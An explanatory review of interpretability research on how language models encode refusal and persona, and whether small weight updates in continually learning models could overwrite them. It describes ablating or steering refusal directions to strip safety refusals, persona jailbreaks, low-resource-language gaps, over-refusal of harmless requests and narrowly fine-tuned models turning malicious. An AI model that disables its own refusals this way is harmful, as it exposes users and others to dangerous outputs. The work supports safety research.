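# Compact encoding of refusal and persona in language models, and whether small weight updates can overwrite it

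## What are refusal, personas and confined updates?

Refusal is what a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude does when it declines a harmful request. A persona is the character the model shows across conversations, which might be warm or curt, candid or flattering. Developers instil both through training, which stores them in the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the network. Some of this behaviour is encoded compactly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the model's internal activity governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models.

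That result raises a question about models that keep learning after release. Many designs for such models freeze nearly all the weights and train only a small part, which is called a confined update. This is meant to protect what the model has already learned. If one direction controls whether a model refuses, could a small trainable part that writes to that direction change the decision for every user and topic, even when its training data had nothing to do with safety? The answer depends on how the model stores refusal and character, and on what the small part can affect.

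### The residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. Each layer then reads the list and adds an amount to each number in it. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, and the running list that all the layers read from and add to is the residual stream.

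Each layer makes two additions. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each token separately. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

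(The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) After the last layer the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

Each block adds to the stream rather than replacing it. The final activation is therefore the starting list plus the contributions of every block. With two blocks in each layer, a 32-layer model has 64 such contributions. Whatever an early block adds stays available to all later blocks unless one of them adds its opposite. A new module attached halfway up the stack adds to the same sum, and later layers have no separate channel that distinguishes its contribution from the rest.

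### Directions, steering and ablation

An activation with a few thousand numbers is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. The projection of an activation onto a direction is how far the activation extends along it, which equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Many researchers hypothesize that models represent many concepts as directions, with the projection indicating how strongly the concept is present. Researchers have reported such directions for concepts including truth, sentiment and humour.

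Suppose a model's activations consist of three numbers, and average (4, 5, 1) over a set of harmful requests and (1, 1, 1) over a set of harmless ones. The difference between the averages is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). In a real model, this is the refusal direction, which separates mean activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. The harmful average has a projection onto this direction of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless average has a projection of 1.4. The third number in an activation doesn't affect the projection, because the direction's third component is 0. A new request with the activation (2, 1, 3) therefore has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, close to that of the harmless average.

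A projection that separates the two sets shows only a correlation. Harmful requests share topics and vocabulary as well as the answer they get, so a direction might correspond to mentions of weapons without influencing the reply. Researchers therefore test for influence by intervening on the activations while the model runs.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation. Adding (3, 4, 0) to the new request's activation gives (5, 5, 3) and raises the projection from 2 to 7. If the model now refuses a harmless request, adding the direction is sufficient to produce refusal. Ablation subtracts the activation's component along the direction, here 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0). This leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has a projection of zero, and doesn't change anything at right angles to the direction. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, the direction is necessary for refusal. Arditi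 and colleagues got both results, so they describe the direction as necessary and sufficient.

The word "sufficient" should be read with caution because strong steering can push activations to values that no ordinary text produces. How later layers respond to those values may differ from how the model normally arrives at a refusal. Ablation has a similar weakness because removing a component from every activation can also disturb other computations that use it. Experimenters therefore check that the model otherwise behaves as before.

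### How training instils refusal and character

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, compares two models' responses to a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, gave the name, then continued with fragments about a governor, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

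That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers to example requests, token by token. Preference fine-tuning works on whole responses. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. The newest kind rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

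Models can learn to refuse through instruction fine-tuning, where developers include refusals among the example answers, or through preference training, where raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Making models both helpful and harmless was an early use of RLHF, which Lambert says carries over to new domains far better than instruction fine-tuning does. Refusal has to carry over to new requests because no training set can include every harmful one. It can also carry over too far, causing over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests as well. Among the models that Arditi and colleagues examined, the Llama and Gemma models learned to refuse through preference training, and Qwen and Yi through fine-tuning on examples.

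The same process produces character. A model might tell a user who is panicking about a presentation that they will be fine and should stop overthinking it, or it might acknowledge the stress and suggest one quick practice run. Both replies contain usable advice, so raters who keep preferring the gentler one are selecting a manner, and over many thousands of comparisons that manner becomes a stable trait of the assistant. Training adjusts whichever weights improve the score, and nobody chooses where in the network refusal and character end up, so experiments are needed to find where they are and how widely they spread.

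### Three claims about compactness

Discussions of how "shallow" or "localised" safety training is often run together three different claims:

- The behaviour has a low-dimensional handle in the activations: moving the activations along one direction, or a few, switches it.
- The behaviour depends on few weights: removing a small set of them destroys it and leaves general ability mostly intact.
- A small update can change the behaviour.

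All three may be true of refusal, but none entails another, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported all three.

A single direction can control refusal even if many weights contribute to it. The residual stream is a sum, so the projection of the final activation onto a direction is also a sum, with one term for each block that wrote to the stream. Sixty-four blocks that each add 0.1 along the refusal direction produce a projection of 6.4, and so does a single block that adds 6.4. Steering and ablation act on the total, so they work equally well in both cases. But in the first case, deleting any one block would hardly matter, and no small set of weights would account for the projection.

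Conversely, refusal can depend on a few weights even if no single direction switches it on or off as a whole. For example, a few weights might carry information about the request forward to the point where the reply begins. Removing them would ruin refusal, but the information they carry could occupy a hundred dimensions, with different patterns for fraud, weapons and self-harm.

A weight update can be small because it changes few weights, changes every weight by a tiny amount, or is learned from very little data. *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?* (Cohen and Shapira, 2026) describes an example of the first kind, in which Takehi and colleagues had a frontier model edit 131,072 weights of a small language model, about 0.016 percent of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1. The edit broke a loop that had been hiding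 an ability the model already had, so the gain does not mean that mathematical ability sits in those weights. Before the edit, 93 percent of the model's answers hit the length limit without reaching a final answer, and afterwards 33 percent did.

Cohen and Shapira themselves trained a network to read a one-paragraph description of a task and write a weight update for a 2-billion-parameter model. The update raised the model's score on 59 of 75 benchmarks and lowered it on 8. They say it works largely by correcting tendencies that interfere with the task, such as preferring a certain label or giving long answers. Refusing is also a tendency, so this kind of update might change it too, but neither experiment tested this.

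So a small update may be able to change a behaviour even if thousands of components produce it. A new module need only add a large enough contribution along the right direction, even if the weights it changes played no part in the behaviour before. But the existence of such a direction does not guarantee that a given module can change the behaviour. The module may be active only on certain inputs, later layers may offset what it adds, or its training data may not lead it to write along that direction. To change refusal everywhere, the module would have to write along the direction on nearly every input.

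### Why confine learning, and who does it

Researchers confine updates mainly to prevent catastrophic forgetting, rather than for safety. A neural network trained on new material tends to lose what it knew before, because the new learning overwrites weights that the old knowledge relied on. One remedy is replay, which mixes old training data in with the new, but the old data keeps growing, and current models have been through so many stages of training that replaying data from all of them is awkward. Confining updates avoids forgetting by leaving most of the weights unchanged.

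There are three common ways to confine an update. An adapter, usually LoRA, is a small trainable matrix added to a frozen weight matrix. A memory layer holds a large table of entries and reads only the few that match the current input, so training can change those entries and leave the others unchanged. A sparse parameter set is a chosen fraction of the model's existing weights that is trained while the rest stay frozen.

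Some ways of confining updates prevent forgetting much better than others. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model a sequence of 1,000 facts and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 percent when all the weights could change, by 71 percent with LoRA, and by only 11 percent when training could change just the memory entries most specific to the new facts. The LoRA result shows that training few parameters can still disturb a model considerably. The adapters were small, but they were attached to every attention and feed-forward matrix. Using a memory layer was not enough by itself to prevent forgetting, which returned when training could change every entry the model used for the new facts, probably because some entries serve general purposes. The test could not detect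 a loss of refusal because it used a base model that had not been trained to refuse.

It is still unclear whether a model can keep accumulating facts in its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tracks invented facts through up to 100 later updates. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact mostly learned to recite it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 points to 5.4.

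Adapters are nevertheless widely used commercially for one-off customisation. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers tune Gemini models with LoRA, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article in Transformer. The article also describes Google's Titans, a research design closer to continuous learning, in which a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the core model stays frozen.

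As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that keeps changing its own weights in use. ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences, as Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, but these memories are text that the model reads, and its weights don't change. The closest product is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains the model on user interactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. These updates are not confined, since they adjust all the weights, and Cursor runs a set of evaluations before each release. Noeri, a startup that announced $110 million in funding in November, sells AIs for businesses. Its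 article *The plural of intelligence* describes them as learning from real work, partly by refining their skills and tools. In research, Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had an open 27-billion-parameter model diagnose its own errors and edit its own weights, which made it 6.6 points more accurate on new problems. A product that learned this way between evaluations would lack the check that Cursor applies to each version. At Davos in January, in remarks quoted by Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that once a model keeps learning after deployment, the safety tests it passed earlier "may not be valid anymore".

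## Is refusal carried by a single direction?

Arditi and colleagues claimed that one direction controls refusal, based on tests of open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Researchers have since reproduced the central result in newer models and other languages. They have also found other directions that control refusal, differences between kinds of refusal, and a separate representation of whether a request is harmful.

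### Extracting and testing the direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues collected activations on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They used the last few tokens of the prompt, which belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, the difference in means is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t),$$

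where $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$. This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and position. The researchers then used another 32 instructions of each kind to pick the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on anything else. The refusal direction is therefore the winner of a search, and the formula alone doesn't reveal its meaning. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

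The final tests used 100 new harmful instructions and 100 new harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Ablating the direction largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body.

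The direction passes the tests for both necessity and sufficiency, but other directions might pass them too. These experiments did not include a search for others, so they do not show that the direction is unique.

A permanent edit to a model's weights can have exactly the same effect as the ablation. In the largest models of each family, this edit changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

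The edit's effect on refusal varied widely between model families. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the edited Qwen models had attack success rates of 78 to 84 percent with their default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The edited Llama 2 models had rates of 4 to 23 percent. Without the system prompt, the Llama 2 rates rose to between 61 and 80 percent, while the Qwen rates barely changed. The Llama 2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that its wording did not fully explain the lower rates. Since the edited models could no longer represent the direction, the Llama 2 models must have had another way to produce refusals.

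### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation, rather than averaged activations, to find directions that control refusal while leaving replies to harmless requests unchanged. Ablating these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40 percent less than ablating the difference in means did. Part of the drop from ablating the difference in means therefore comes from components that aren't necessary for controlling refusal.

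They then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Given $N$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the region is the cone

$$R_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\},$$

which contains every mixture of the basis directions with no negative amounts. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. The effect weakened as the number of dimensions grew, and it did so faster in smaller models. One possible reason is that the larger models have longer activations, 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one, which leaves more room for perpendicular directions.

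A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one mechanism for refusing. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first two numbers in an activation add up to more than 5, and a harmful request produces 4 and 3. Setting the first number to zero leaves a sum of 3, and setting the second to zero leaves 4, so ablating either direction stops the refusal. Adding 6 to either number makes the model refuse a request that produces 0 and 0. Both directions, and every direction between them, are therefore "necessary" and "sufficient", even though the model follows one rule. Ablating the direction halfway between them has a stronger effect than ablating either one, because it leaves 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0.

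Wollschläger and colleagues therefore asked whether their directions were independent. Ablating one direction in early layers often weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, because the network's computations mix them. They introduced a stricter condition than perpendicularity, representational independence, under which ablating either direction leaves the other's strength in the activations unchanged at every layer examined. Several directions met this condition and still affected refusal far more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together had a larger effect than ablating the difference in means.

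The paper concludes that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. There is strong evidence that several independent signals contribute to refusal, but the model could still add them into a single sum later, as in the toy example, where the two numbers are independent and their effects add up. All the searches also aimed for the same target replies, which the researchers had produced with the original direction, so the method may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

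Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, also found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 models and in Qwen 3 reasoning models. Ablating them worked better than ablating subspaces found with other methods. It is still unclear how the subspaces from different methods relate to one another.

### Different kinds of refusal

A model may decline because a request is dangerous, because it lacks the information, or because the question makes no sense. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, tasks beyond the model's abilities, incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

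Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities and unclear questions formed another.

Steering along these directions nevertheless had similar results. With any of the 11, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of the requests it should refuse and at least 93 percent of those it should answer. Steering this strongly makes the model refuse almost everything, so even very different directions would produce similar figures. But Joad and colleagues also varied the strength and found that refusal and over-refusal rose together along every direction, though more gradually for some of the non-safety categories. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording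 of the refusals. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused after Joad and colleagues ablated one direction.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
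|---|---|---|---|
| One category (range over 11) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 81% | 70% | 87% |

The mixture may work so much better because its direction is closer to each category's direction than those directions are to one another. If 11 directions all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a similarity of 0.74 with each of them. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from four datasets, so their direction was a mixture too. Joad and colleagues write that ablating a direction from general safety refusals makes safety refusals collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because that direction reversed only 2 to 14 percent of refusals in this test.

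To see what the directions share, the same researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. A small core of features appeared across the refusal categories, while many others were specific to one or a few categories. Some of these specific features affect whether the model refuses, as well as the style of its refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that, in Gemma 2 9B, ablating features aligned with refusals of harmful content, or with refusals to reveal the system prompt, selectively reduced refusal in the matching category.

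*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains one prompt that a model should refuse because the answer is unknowable, one it should refuse for safety, and an answerable counterpart to each. The prompts in a set share a topic and similar wording, which controls for the differences in subject and phrasing that can distort comparisons between separate datasets. The researchers kept only sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended, so the test is limited to clear cases.

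At the layer where the two refusal directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, or an angle of about 38 to 46 degrees. A simple classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their counterparts also identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. One explanation is that safety refusals depend mostly on the shared component, while knowledge refusals rely more on a separate signal.

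That separate signal becomes prominent only in the last layers. When Son and colleagues translated the final-layer directions into words, the shared one favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

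How much safety refusals and "don't know" answers overlap may depend on the extraction method. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction for "don't know" answers in the late layers of Qwen3 1.7B and treats it as distinct from the safety direction. This direction came from a trained classifier, whereas the difference in means also picked up the question's topic and how recent its subject was. The ten words the classifier's direction promoted most were all forms of "as", which is how the model usually opens such answers.

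Models may also encode over-refusal, the wrongful refusal of harmless requests, less compactly than refusal of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations during over-refusal need substantially more dimensions to account for 80 percent of their variation. Some of that variation could come from the topics of the requests, so the measurement doesn't establish how many dimensions control the decision to refuse.

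### Recognising harm and refusing

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by using harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless ones they had refused.

At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's representation of a harmful request it accepted was close to those of other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last token of the chat template, it was close to those of accepted harmless requests. So the earlier position reflects whether the request is harmful, and the later one reflects whether the model is about to accept or refuse it. Zhao and colleagues' conference slides report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the directions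 extracted at the two positions in Llama 2.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates don't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to bake a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to build a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed it to "No", which suggests that this direction does not represent danger.

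A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out a weakness in this test. Answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it, so the result might undermine the idea that the direction controls refusal in the full sense. The researchers replied that they agreed the direction's effect may be shallow and that it may directly elicit words with a negative meaning. They left open whether models represent the more abstract idea of declining.

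The separation matters for models that keep learning, because training could change the decision to refuse without changing what the model recognises as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely affected their representation of harmfulness. They used that representation to build a detector for unsafe requests. On Qwen2, it identified 75 percent of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, while Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe requests, identified 17.8 percent. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the two directions so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

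If the refusal direction mainly governs how a reply begins, its compactness might come from the training examples. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examined this in OLMo-2 1B, whose training data is openly available. The training signal on the first token of refusals accounted for the resulting direction. Repetitive openings concentrated the changes in a few dimensions, while more varied openings spread them out and made refusal harder to remove by ablation. This is a case study of one small model with synthetic fine-tuning data. If the result holds more widely, developers could make refusal less compact by varying how their example refusals begin.

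### Other languages

The refusal direction carries over between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. Ablating a direction extracted from English alone greatly reduced refusal in all the languages that the models normally handled safely. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked, with compliance near or above 90 percent across those languages. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel. Training in one language that changes this direction would therefore probably affect refusal in other languages too.

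Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, the three main models complied with 57 to 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4 to 10 percent in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to 0 percent in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues trace such gaps to how distinctly the models represent harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters in English but much less distinct ones in German, Thai and Chinese. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) likewise found in *Minionese* that harmful requests in languages with little training data project too weakly onto the refusal direction to trigger refusal. In these cases the direction still works, but the request doesn't activate it enough.

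### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them a second place to hold a decision. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. The results depended on what happened to the chain of thought:

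| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

Steering worked less well with the original reasoning in place than without it. Reasoning written under steering had the opposite effect, and it still led the model to answer nearly half the requests after the steering ended. Keeping the original text fixed is artificial, though, because a weight update would be active while the model writes its reasoning. The 94 percent result is therefore more relevant to weight updates. The experiment covered only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

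Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the feed-forward network in most layers with several smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to send each token to a few of them. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Steering along one direction in the residual stream gave attack success rates of 65 to 95 percent, even though different tokens pass through different experts.

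The refusal signal was unevenly spread among the experts. A direction computed from one expert's output recovered on average 78 percent of the full effect when the researchers chose the best expert and location, and 54 percent at the location that worked best for the whole layer. Experts that the router used more often for harmful prompts did not reliably yield effective directions. *RARE* (2026) offers a possible reason: routing changed much less between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request than between different requests. The router mostly follows the subject of the request, while the refusal signal travels in the stream that all the experts share.

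Most of the evidence that refusal involves more than one direction comes from small models. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but Wollschläger and colleagues tested none above 14 billion, and Joad and colleagues none above 9 billion. None of these studies examined the internals of a proprietary model such as Claude or GPT-6. Larger models may have more independent directions, as the trend in cone size tentatively suggests, and stronger reasoning may give them more ways to recover a refusal.

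### What survives of the claim

A single direction can be enough to turn refusal on or off in every family of open models that researchers have tested, including mixtures of experts. This also holds for a reasoning model, provided its reasoning can change too. But refusal does not depend on that direction alone. Edited Llama 2 models still refused when given a system prompt, some kinds of refusal have their own components, and a written chain of thought can restore some of the refusal that steering removes.

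The narrower claim is already a concern for a module that keeps learning, because a large enough shift along a shared direction could affect refusal across many topics and languages at once. The underlying structure of refusal matters more for defence. If several independent directions can each weaken refusal, a safeguard that monitors only the difference-in-means direction could miss a change along another. Further training may also rotate the monitored direction itself.

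## Are character traits carried by directions, and does narrow training move them?

A model that refuses dangerous requests can still flatter its users, invent facts or give reckless advice. The averaging method that yields the refusal direction also yields directions for these character traits, and training on a narrow subject can push a model along them. In several experiments, models trained only on bad medical advice or insecure code gave malicious answers about other subjects. A module that keeps learning from users could be trained on similar data, so it matters how models represent these traits and how easily training shifts them.

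### From a description to a vector

A persona vector is a direction for one character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors in 2025, and Lambert describes the steps. The method starts with a trait's name and a plain description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A strong language model uses the description to write pairs of system prompts, one that calls for the trait and one that suppresses it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, for 100 answers per trait. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both.

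Like the refusal direction, the persona vector $v_l$ at layer $l$ is a difference in mean activations, in this case between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. It uses activations averaged over all the tokens of each answer, whereas the refusal direction uses activations from the end of the prompt. Researchers usually compute the vector at several layers and keep the one that steers most strongly.

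Steering adds $\alpha v_l$ to the activation at every token. Lambert illustrates this with a model steered towards "evil". With $\alpha = 0.5$ its advice is slightly less ethical, with 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and with 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Vectors can also be combined. Feng and colleagues, whose work the textbook summarises, extracted ten vectors for the opposite ends of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. For nine of the ten, the measured trait rose almost linearly with the amount added. Vectors from different dimensions were nearly perpendicular, so changing one trait mostly left the others unchanged.

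A persona vector includes everything that differs on average between the two groups of answers, such as tone and vocabulary. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited the same trait in several ways. Every resulting vector steered the model, but each brought out a different side of the trait, so there is no single "evil vector" that every extraction would recover.

### The Assistant Axis

A chat model has an overall character as well as separate traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for where that character lies among the others a model can play. They assigned 275 roles, including consultant, reviewer, bard, ghost and leviathan, to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge separated the answers in which the model fully took on the role from those in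 which it still identified itself as an AI. The researchers averaged the activations within each group for each role, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the leading component had fantastical characters at one end and professional roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The default assistant, answering without a role, lay almost at the professional end. It lay nearer the middle of the other components, which also differed more between models. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors.

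Steering away from the assistant end made models more willing to take on other identities. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen normally said Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, which otherwise worked 65 to 89 percent of the time. The refusal rate rose only slightly in some models. The models mostly still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, so changing a model's character can prevent harm without making it refuse.

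The axis is a useful scale, but it may not be the only direction that separates the assistant from its alternatives. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and explicitly treats it as a measurement scale rather than the only assistant direction. Some of the features the paper examines are almost inactive during ordinary assistant replies, yet steering them still moves the model along the axis.

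Models also move along the axis during conversations, without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject. Coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them well away from it. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Most of this drift therefore seems to be a response to the user's latest message, although earlier turns influence what the user writes.

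A role's distance from the assistant partly predicts harmful answers, but equally distant roles can differ in how harmful they are. When Qwen was given a role and then asked a harmful question, distance correlated moderately with harmful answers. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

*ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 frontier models from 10 organisations and reports that persona can drift even in coding, during long sessions with AI agents. The size of the drift varied between models, and it mainly affected their tone and how they described themselves. Compacting the earlier conversation did not reliably reset it, but a single anchoring message largely restored the intended manner. A model's character can therefore change temporarily while its weights stay fixed, so a test of a model that learns would need to separate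 this from a lasting change.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection and $\tau$ is the minimum. If $\tau$ is 5, an activation with a projection of 7 stays as it is, because 7 − 5 is 2 and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. For an activation with a projection of 2, the difference is −3, so the rule adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 5, whereas ordinary steering would have shifted both activations.

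Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without reducing performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds on these tests and reported the best, so new tests might show a smaller benefit. In one simulated conversation, a distressed user wanted to talk only to the model. The model welcomed the idea when uncapped, but warned that isolation is unhealthy when capped.

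### Directions that predate the assistant

Post-training gives the assistant its character, but the directions along which that character varies exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same leading components in Gemma 2's base and chat models. Adding the Assistant Axis to base models made them describe themselves more often as supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose.

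Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through 17 stages of the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the prompts described a character named Alex and asked what Alex would do. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining and may have formed earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The evil vector had reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

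The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they still steered the finished chat model. Instruction fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector's effect, while the evil and sycophantic vectors lost strength during preference training. Results were similar on another model, Apertus 8B. Post-training therefore seems to make a model express these traits less strongly without removing the directions, so later training can use them again.

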